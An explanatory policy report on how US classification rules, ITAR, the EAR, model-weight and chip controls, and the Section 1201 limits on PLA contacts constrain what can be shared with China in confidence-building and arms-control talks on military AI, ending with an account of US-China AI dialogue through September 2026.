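# US export controls and information-sharing restrictions on military AI, and their effect on arms-control cooperation

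## What information do rivals exchange to limit the risks of military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, for anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The United States restricts what its officials, companies and researchers may share with other countries about such systems, largely through export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or technical information go to a foreign country or person. The aim is to keep rivals, above all China and Russia, from gaining a military advantage. Washington would have to agree with these same rivals on how to test military AI, how to warn of accidents and where not to use it. Any such agreement requires each side to give the other some information, and how much depends on the kind of agreement.

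Suppose the software on an uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea mistakes a Chinese frigate for something else, and the boat turns and approaches it at speed. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether someone ordered the approach, whether the software worked as designed in a situation its designers had not foreseen, or whether it has broken down. The boat's own commanders may not know either, and they cannot call it back if the radio link has failed.

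Before an uncrewed American boat approaches a Chinese frigate, the Chinese navy would want to know whether such boats patrol the area, how close they are designed to come, and whether they return fire. The American navy would want to know how the frigate's crew would treat an uncrewed boat. Afterwards, both would want to know whether the approach was deliberate, whether any fault affects the other boats, and whether to believe the answers.

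Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that if an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country has to guess whether the other side's leaders intended the attack or it was an accident. They acknowledge that this problem predates AI, since governments never fully control their human forces either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues blame a combination of machine error and human judgement. They write that the commander of a nearby US ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but trusted the cruiser's system more than himself and kept quiet. AI adds more actions that leaders may or may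 not have ordered, and leaves less time to interpret them. In September 2026 a group of US and Chinese security experts warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack by the other government, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### Six levels of disclosure

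The things one side might tell the other about the patrol boat fall into six levels.

1. Policy: what a government intends, permits and forbids, including notice of where and when it will operate a system. An example is a public statement that the boats will not fire unless someone fires on them.
2. Vocabulary: what the words mean. Two navies might agree on when to call a boat "autonomous" and when to call it remotely piloted.
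3. Test methods: how to find out whether a system works, such as a procedure for checking ship-recognition software in fog, glare and heavy seas.
4. Test results: how well a particular system did, for instance how often this boat's software mistakes a warship for a fishing vessel in fog.
5. Weaknesses: what makes a particular system fail. A certain arrangement of deck lights might reliably fool the software.
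6. Designs or model weights: the system itself. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work, and whoever holds the weights of the boat's recognition model can run it.

Levels three to five fall under testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which is used to find out whether a system does what it should and when it fails. Restrictions under US law depend instead on the kind of item and the recipient.

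These kinds of information are listed roughly from harmless to dangerous, but they pose different risks. A test method reveals nothing about the American boat, though it may help the rival build a more reliable boat of its own. A rival who learns a weakness can defeat the boat, and one who has the weights can copy it and search the copy for weaknesses.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that a state's claim that its system malfunctioned is more believable if it had disclosed the fault before the incident. This would help a rival commander judge whether the incident was an accident, but the disclosure would also help anyone who wanted to make the system malfunction.

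### Agreements that need only notice of behaviour

Two Cold War agreements relied almost entirely on the first level. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and ships and aircraft from both navies made threatening runs at the other side. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the navies agreed to stay out of each other's formations, use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close by, and not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. Each usually gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. They exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review the record. Neither navy had to tell the other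 how its radars or torpedoes worked to do any of this.

The INCSEA agreement between the US and Soviet navies seems to have helped. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. That is one official's judgement, and other things had changed between the two navies by then, but both sides kept holding the yearly meeting. It took place in Moscow as late as May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The United States and China have similar agreements from 1998 and 2014, but their record is worse. Horowitz and Scharre note that air and naval incidents between the two countries have continued.

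The second agreement, of May 1988, covers launches of long-range ballistic missiles from land and from submarines. An unannounced test can look like the start of an attack. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each side to tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. For a submarine, whose safety depends on its location staying secret, the notifying side need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area. It may also make the impact area as large as it likes. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept sending the notices during its invasion of Ukraine. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes the exchange as still running and lists a similar agreement between Russia and China.

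Three years later the same two governments signed START I, a treaty that cut their strategic weapons and required more detailed launch notices. Besides the date and the two areas, the notifying side had to give the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its flight data, the type of modulation, and whether it would encrypt the signal. These details affect whether the other side can record and read data on the missile's performance. That matters for checking what kind of missile it is, though nobody needs the details to avoid panicking at a launch.

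The 1972 and 1988 agreements are confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding, such as a hotline or advance notice. Such measures are usually voluntary, and many are not formal agreements, though these two are. START I is arms control, which means agreed limits on weapons or their use, with or without means of checking compliance. A confidence-building measure leaves each side with the forces it had. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up is also a confidence-building measure, because it restrains neither country's AI and comes with no verification or enforcement. The two categories can overlap. Horowitz and Scharre include a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch among their confidence-building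 measures, though it also limits what a state may do with a weapon.

An agreement modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement would reduce some of the risk from the patrol boat. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" and reasonably argue that it might work because outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they cannot see its code. A government could also act alone by declaring that its boats will return fire but never fire first. If every navy did the same, no boat would fire the first shot. But the rule would last only as long as nobody gained by breaking it. In the First World War, submarines could not stop and search merchant ships, as the law required, without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and compliance broke down.

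Other agreements require rivals to share more than how their systems behave. A common test standard, which is a written specification of how to run a test and what counts as a pass, requires them to share at least vocabulary and test methods. Verifying a limit requires still more. For example, if the parties promise that no boat will choose a target without a human's approval, an inspector would have to examine the software and how it connects to the weapons, because a boat that waits for approval may look identical from the frigate's bridge to one that does not. That inspection would require sharing information at level four at least, and probably at levels five and six.

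### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom accept that kind of inspection because inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, insufficient because a state that wants to prove it is not cheating can let the other side in to look.

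They put this into a model with two states. State B could arm in secret and state A wants to know if it does. In each period an attempt to arm costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If B tries, A's monitoring picks up the attempt with probability $\tau$. A deal leaves the two states better off by a total of $S$ than they would be if it collapsed, and A can use that surplus to reward B for complying. B can be trusted to comply if

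$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n - V_p].$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight B gives to the next period, $W_n$ is what conflict would be worth to B once it is armed, and $V_p$ is what B gets if the deal ends in punishment. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is exposed, either because A detects it or because the new weapons appear. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for $\tau$, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum rises if B could arm faster or if the new weapons would matter more.

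B's openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. The more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, and past this maximum A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If A's own spies and satellites already provide the minimum, the two can make a deal without inspections. If not, a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Therefore, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

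Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The cases are important because these arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but there are only a few of them and there are competing explanations. Earlier scholars treated domestic politics as the main factor, and Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements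 possible.

The article is not about AI, but its argument implies that limits on military AI would require intrusive checks. It argues that such checks are more necessary for small items that forces can deploy quickly and that resemble civilian goods, so warships should be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact. Military AI is much more like a cyber weapon. Inspecting the software to see whether a human approves each target could also expose other secrets, including details of sensors, communications and rules of engagement. Confidence-building measures have better prospects because they limit no forces, so a state gains less by cheating on them and its rival can accept knowing less.

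Shoker and colleagues think AI may even reduce the trade-off. Unlike inspectors at a missile factory, outsiders can question a model in a controlled setting and learn what it does without learning how its makers built it. This would place some useful checks at level four instead of level six. But they acknowledge that such tests show only part of what a large model can do. Visitors also can't easily tell whether the model they are testing is the one used in the field.

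### The measures proposed for AI

Most current proposals descend from two lists. Horowitz and Scharre wrote theirs in 2021 with drones and nuclear forces in mind, and offered the ideas as preliminary concepts, not recommendations. The list that Shoker and colleagues published in 2023 came out of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, and dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Put together, and sorted by the highest level of disclosure each measure would normally need, they look like this:

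| Measure | What one side tells the other | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Public principles, codes of conduct | How it means to use AI | 1 |
| Hotlines | Whether it ordered an action | 1 |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | How its drones will behave, and where | 1 |
| Visible or radio markings on drones | How autonomous a given system is | 1–2 |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Where it will not send them | 1 |
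| Human control of nuclear launch, no uncrewed nuclear bombers or submarines | What it will never automate | 1 |
| Talks between militaries or between academics | Intentions and definitions | 1–2 |
| Table-top exercises (simulated crises) | How it would respond | 1–2 |
| Watermarks and records of origin for AI-made content | Which content is machine-made, and how to check | 2–3 |
| Openness about testing, common test standards | How it tests | 3 |
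| Shared civilian safety research, shared datasets and evaluations | Methods and test material | 3 |
| Joint red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | How a model behaves under attack | 4–5 |
| System cards (documents on a model's uses and limits) | Test results and known faults | 4–5 |
| Incident sharing | What went wrong, and perhaps why | 1–5 |

More than half of these measures need nothing beyond the second level, but they can still be difficult to carry out. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. No secrecy rule prevented the call, and one researcher cited by Shoker and colleagues attributed the refusal to officers' fear of being blamed. Markings on drones can fail for other reasons. Nothing forces a navy to mark its drone boats honestly, and operators have sometimes misunderstood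 the automation of their own systems, so a rival reading a marking from a distance is unlikely to understand it better.

Incident sharing spans the widest range, from level one ("One of our boats approached your ship by mistake") to level five (an account of which input misled the software). The other navy would need the level-five account to judge whether the same thing could happen again. Workshop participants in 2023 could not settle which events should count as incidents or why a state would report them accurately.

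The two lists differ on testing. Horowitz and Scharre worry that competition will push militaries to field AI before testing it properly, and common standards would counter that. They also warn that better testing would give adversaries more effective weapons, and they do not say which danger is greater. Shoker and colleagues are less worried because they treat safety and performance as separate lines of research, so states could share the first and withhold the second. But they see a legal obstacle in rules such as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's controls on weapons and related technical data, which govern what testers may show to foreigners. Many AI companies cope by red teaming only with information that the rules do not cover.

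## Which US rules govern what may be told to an adversary about military AI?

Several overlapping bodies of US rules govern what people may tell an adversary about military AI. Lawmakers wrote most of them with missiles, aircraft and nuclear weapons in mind. Each has its own test for what it covers and its own officials who can give permission.

Suppose an American engineer has a test report on the software that a military drone uses to distinguish targets such as tanks from tractors. She is about to meet Chinese engineers who work on the same problem. What she may tell them depends on what the report contains, whether she works for the government, a company or a university, and whether they belong to the Chinese military.

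### Classified information

She first has to check whether the report is classified. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information in any of eight categories if they expect its release to damage national security. The categories include weapons systems and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. A list of camouflage patterns that defeat the drone would therefore very likely be classified, but a general technique for testing image-recognition software should not be.

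The national disclosure policy lets the Defense Department share classified military information with foreign governments, and a committee of officials from several departments oversees the policy. Under the Pentagon directive that applies it, a disclosure must serve US foreign policy and military aims, bring a benefit at least equal to the value of the information, and be limited to what its purpose requires. The recipient must also protect the information about as well as the United States does. Allies can usually meet that condition, but it is hard to see how the Chinese military could. The committee and the defense secretary can grant exceptions. It is a crime for a federal employee to give classified information to a foreign government without approval from the president or the head of the employee's agency.

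A stricter rule applies to information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, as Restricted Data. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Most military AI does not involve such data, but a model trained on warhead designs might reproduce parts of them, so its weights would probably count as Restricted Data. Details of how AI supports the use of nuclear weapons could fall into a related category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. The Act lets the president authorise some sharing with another country under a formal agreement, including for treaty verification.

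### Weapons data and help to foreign forces

Much technical information about weapons is unclassified but still covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR apply to everything on the US Munitions List, which includes armed and unarmed military drones. They also apply to "technical data" and "defense services", the two categories that matter most for talks with an adversary.

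*§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), defines technical data as information "required for" the design, production, operation, testing, maintenance or modification of a defence article, among other activities. The definition also covers software directly related to a defence article. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what a system is for. Giving technical data to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, just as sending it abroad does.

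Defense services, as defined in the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, include helping foreign persons design, test, repair or use defense articles, and training foreign forces. Brown University's *Defense Services*, a guidance page for its academics, warns that even published research can become part of a defense service if someone uses it to train or aid a foreign military unit. So our engineer could email a published paper on testing in fog to a Chinese officer, but if she then helped his unit apply it to its own drone, she might need the State Department's approval. The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition of defense services after looking for activities by Americans that give foreign forces a critical advantage but that the ITAR did not yet cover.

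Approval for China is unlikely. Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists countries for which US policy is to deny licences, including China, Iran and North Korea. The State Department (2021) added Russia in March 2021 after finding that the Russian government had used chemical weapons, but kept a case-by-case exception for government space cooperation. Congress suspended munitions licences for China by statute after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and the president must report to Congress to lift the suspension. Section 126.1 also requires anyone who knows of a transfer to a listed country to inform the State Department immediately.

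Under the ITAR exemption in the eCFR's *§ 126.4 Transfers by or for the United States Government*, a US agency needs no licence to transfer technical data for its own official use, for a cooperative project under a binding international agreement, or for certain aid, sales and security programmes. A company may also make a transfer without a licence if an agency directs it to in writing. At first sight, an agreement on testing between Washington and Beijing would qualify for this exemption and so solve the problem for arms control.

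An American drone maker could not send test data to China just because a binding agreement between the two governments called for it. Section 126.1 makes most ITAR exemptions unavailable for the countries it lists. According to the text that the legal reference site FindLaw published as current in January 2025, the remaining exemptions include an agency's official use, aid and sales programmes, and transfers to a US agency at its request. The exemptions for international agreements and for companies acting on an agency's written direction remain only for Russia, and only for government space cooperation. The State Department would therefore have to license the transfer to China against its own policy or change the rule. It removed Cambodia from the list in November 2025, which made the exemptions available again for that country (State Department, 2025), but removing China would be harder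 because of the 1989 suspension.

The rules for American officials are less clear. "Official use" most naturally describes an official taking technical data abroad for her own agency's purposes. It might also cover handing the data to the other side in a negotiation, since negotiating is the agency's business, but the text is unclear. The official-use exemption remains available for China under section 126.1, yet section 126.4 excludes any export "inconsistent with U.S. arms embargoes" and refers back to section 126.1. The State Department both administers the ITAR and conducts diplomacy, so it could settle the question for its own delegation. A cautious lawyer at another agency would probably want the answer in writing. The exemption expressly forbids contractors to release technical data to anyone from a listed country.

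### Technology with civilian uses

If the drone's maker bought its recognition software from a company that also sells it to ranchers for counting cattle, the software may fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover items with both civilian and military uses and are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Whether this information needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

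When the recipient is a military, the purpose often determines whether an export needs a licence. One rule requires a licence to send certain listed items to military users in China, and covers far more items for Russia. Another, on military intelligence, covers everything subject to the EAR. It also restricts Americans from supporting Chinese military-intelligence work, even if they send no controlled item. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence, including some Chinese universities and research institutes with military ties.

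The EAR also treat some conversations inside the United States as exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing it to a Chinese engineer in a California laboratory therefore counts as an export to China. But the technology must actually reach the person. BIS decided in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

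The EAR protect most academic exchange by excluding published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A narrower exception covers work on technical standards. The ITAR have similar exclusions, but Brown University warns that these do not protect someone who goes on to assist a foreign military.

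### Model weights

The government first tried to control model weights as a category in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry to the Commerce Department's control list, ECCN 4E091. The entry put a licence requirement on the weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations, but it did not cover published weights.

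The Trump administration never enforced the rule, which was to take effect on 15 May 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that two days earlier BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to make their own judgements about risk, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General in November 2025 to determine whether the press release itself counted as a rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026.

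Model weights therefore have no entry of their own on the Commerce list today, but unpublished weights can still count as technology or software under the EAR, so the rules on military users and the Entity List still apply. The weights of a model built for a weapon fall under the ITAR, either as software related to a defence article or as information required to operate one. Published weights are outside the EAR, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers have already lost control of them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

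Commerce can also control a single company's model by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the requirement as covering any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all customers. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026).

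The June letter treated using a model over the internet as an export of the model. The Harvard essay questions whether the law supports this, because a user who sends a prompt receives only an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay predicts that the government will reply that a rival can "distil" a model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the EAR do not treat showing someone a finished program as a deemed export. The text of the rules better supports the essay's position, but the withdrawal left the legal question open. This matters for arms control because, if access is an export, even letting a rival's experts question a model from the outside, the kind of check that Shoker and colleagues describe, could require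 a licence.

### Chips and computing power

Chip controls have little to do with what the engineer may say, though they get most of the public attention. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train and run AI.

The restrictions have both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licence applications to export certain chips to China. To qualify, an independent laboratory must confirm what the chips can do, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips still need a licence. Holland & Knight (2026) describe guidance confirming that certain advanced chips need one wherever they are going if the recipient or its ultimate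 parent has its headquarters in China.

Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips they could not legally import, for example from a data centre in Malaysia that had bought them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR.

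The interim final rule of November 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. It also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

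Summaries give different dates for this rule because it came out in stages. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, and the rule went on public display the next day. According to Morrison Foerster, it took effect when it was published on 19 November. Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

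These rules restrict computing power, including chips, related software and technology, and the know-how for making the chips. They do not cover a conversation about how to test a drone or warn of an accident. A joint safety test could fall under them only if it needed restricted hardware in China or a very large amount of rented computing power.

### Contact with the Chinese military

One law does regulate meetings themselves. Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 forbids the defence secretary from authorising exchanges between the US armed forces and China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), if these would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, experiments related to a transformation in warfare, military technology transfers, and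 visits to Defense Department laboratories. The list covers most of what a military would use AI for, particularly since it includes "other advanced capabilities of the Armed Forces".

Section 1201 still permits some talks with the PLA. It exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises, and leaves the defence secretary to judge what other exposure is inappropriate. The secretary could reasonably conclude that talks between American and Chinese officers about how drones should operate near ships would expose nothing sensitive, or could cite the same section to refuse them. The section does not apply to diplomats, companies or universities. The Wolf Amendment separately restricts NASA's dealings with China.

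### The engineer and the test report

If the engineer works for the company that makes the drone, the drone is on the Munitions List, and her Chinese counterparts work for a PLA research institute, the rules apply to the six levels of disclosure roughly as follows.

| Level | What she might tell them | Main rule | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | The Pentagon's published rules on human control of weapons | None for published policy; classification for secret rules of engagement | No one needed for published policy; the Defense Department for the rest |
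| 2. Vocabulary | What the report means by "false alarm" | Usually none | Usually no one |
| 3. Test methods | How to test recognition in fog | None for handing over a published method; ITAR for an unpublished one, or for help in using either | State Department |
| 4. Test results | How often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank in fog | Probably ITAR; possibly classification | State Department; the Defense Department if it clears the figure for publication |
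| 5. Weaknesses | The netting pattern that hides a tank from the drone | Very likely classification; otherwise ITAR | Defense Department, under the disclosure policy; State Department if unclassified |
| 6. Designs or weights | The recognition model itself | ITAR, and often classification | Same as level 5, with almost no prospect of approval |

Her employer's contract is likely to restrict her before any of these rules do. Defence contracts commonly forbid a company to release unclassified information about the work without the government's approval, and technical reports usually carry a marking that limits who may read them.

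The law is clearest at the two ends of the table and difficult to apply in the middle, where most cooperation on testing would take place. One difficulty at level three is deciding when conversation becomes assistance. If she says "we test in fog as well as in clear weather", she has stated a general engineering principle. If she spends an afternoon helping the institute find out why its own fog tests give misleading results, she has probably provided a defense service, even if she never mentions the American drone. Many useful exchanges would fall between these two cases, and the ITAR do not specify exactly where assistance begins.

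At level four, whether a test result is controlled depends on whether it is "required for" the operation or testing of the drone. Operators need to know when to distrust the software, so a table of error rates by weather, altitude and target probably qualifies. A single figure, such as an overall error rate of 4%, looks more like a general description, though a careful company lawyer would still treat it as controlled. If the Defense Department approves the figure for public release, anyone may repeat it. The company cannot get the same result by publishing the report on its own. The State Department argued in a 2015 proposal that technical data does not enter the public domain if someone publishes it without authorisation. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment allows that position.

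The netting pattern in level five is dangerous to disclose because it would help China hide its tanks. If instead a certain kind of roof made the drone mistake a hospital for a military depot, both countries would have an interest in China knowing. Classification officials can consider that interest when they weigh the harm of release, and can declassify the fact. The ITAR, however, contain no general exemption for safety warnings to a listed country.

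#### If she works for the government

An official in government talks can usually say more if someone senior has approved it first. She could deliver levels one and two from an agreed script. For unclassified methods and results, she might rely on the ITAR's official-use exemption, with the uncertainty described above. For classified results or weaknesses, she would need a decision under the disclosure policy or from the president. Section 1201 would apply if she represented the armed forces in a meeting with the PLA, but not if she were a State Department diplomat meeting Chinese diplomats. A contractor on the American delegation may be the only person present who understands the report, but could not use the official's exemption to hand over technical data.

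#### If she works for a university

An academic has more freedom at level three and sometimes at level four. If she tested a publicly available recognition model, intends to publish, and accepted no restrictions on publication or foreign participation, her method and results are likely to count as fundamental research. She could present them to Chinese scientists at a conference or in Track 2 talks, held between non-officials, that may inform governments. She would still have to avoid helping PLA members apply the work to their weapons.

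The exclusion does not help if her university accepted secrecy restrictions to get the drone maker's report. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, of breaking the arms export law in a research project for the US Air Force. He had let graduate students from China and Iran work with technical data on a system for controlling drones in flight, and taken project material on a trip to China. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. The case involved no arms sale or classified documents, which may explain why university lawyers are cautious about much more ordinary exchanges.

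In each version the Chinese side would need permission under its own laws to answer.

### Restriction by request

The US government can also ask researchers to hold back without invoking any of these rules. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were advancing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption.

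The NSA disputes at least part of this. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) said on 8 December that the agency was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause research into the encryption that protects online banking and private messages. It is therefore uncertain exactly what the government asked for.

The day before VandeHei's report, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement does not mention a request to pause. In it, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but they also announced that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish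 their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They told the public that the weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat, and that the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them, but withheld the weaknesses themselves from everyone, including American researchers.

Requests like this have a precedent in the same field. In 1981 a study group formed at the NSA's urging recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for review before publication, and some did. A voluntary arrangement can take effect faster than a regulation and cover research that export rules do not. Companies are formally free to refuse, but the June letter to Anthropic shows that the government can follow a request with an order. VandeHei compares the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of new models to "a secret regulatory regime". An engineer who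 wants to share a safety finding with Chinese researchers can look up the ITAR and apply for a licence, however poor her chances. If the restriction is a private understanding between her employer and an intelligence agency, she has no published text to consult and may not know the restriction exists.

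## What have the United States and China agreed to exchange on AI?

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have published matching statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments should hold a dialogue on AI, and that they should have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has also described an exchange of methods for testing AI models before release and an agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither appears in Chinese public accounts of the talks.

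### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese. They issued no joint statement. The United States said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that it had raised China's misuse of the technology. In its own account, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, so export controls were already in dispute at the first meeting. The two governments held no second round while President Biden was in office.

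In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan quotes from the White House readout. The Chinese readout had nearly the same wording. This is a level-one commitment about policy, and neither government had to say where it uses AI in its nuclear forces. The commitment is also narrow, because a president could keep it by making the final decision himself, even if he based that decision on a warning that came entirely from an AI system.

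Reports differ on what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed about AI in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) wrote that after the summit the two countries had agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but had announced few details. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) wrote that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. They probably agreed to talk and settled little else. The wider summit was similarly vague. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, however, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' readouts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

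Some former American officials wanted the talks because they would reveal information about China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI. Chow reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it". That may be a good reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little, as Coe and Vaynman's model would predict.

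Relations over AI got worse during the summer. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless. According to Asia Times (2026), the two AI subjects at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington later that month were intellectual property and the risks of the most advanced models.

### The New York meeting and the White House summit

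On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might next meet in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on trade by China's state news agency Xinhua, gave AI a single sentence at the end and did not mention a notification system.

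According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This made it easier to agree on a channel than it would have been in Geneva, where the Chinese side had raised the restrictions, but it did not resolve the dispute over them.

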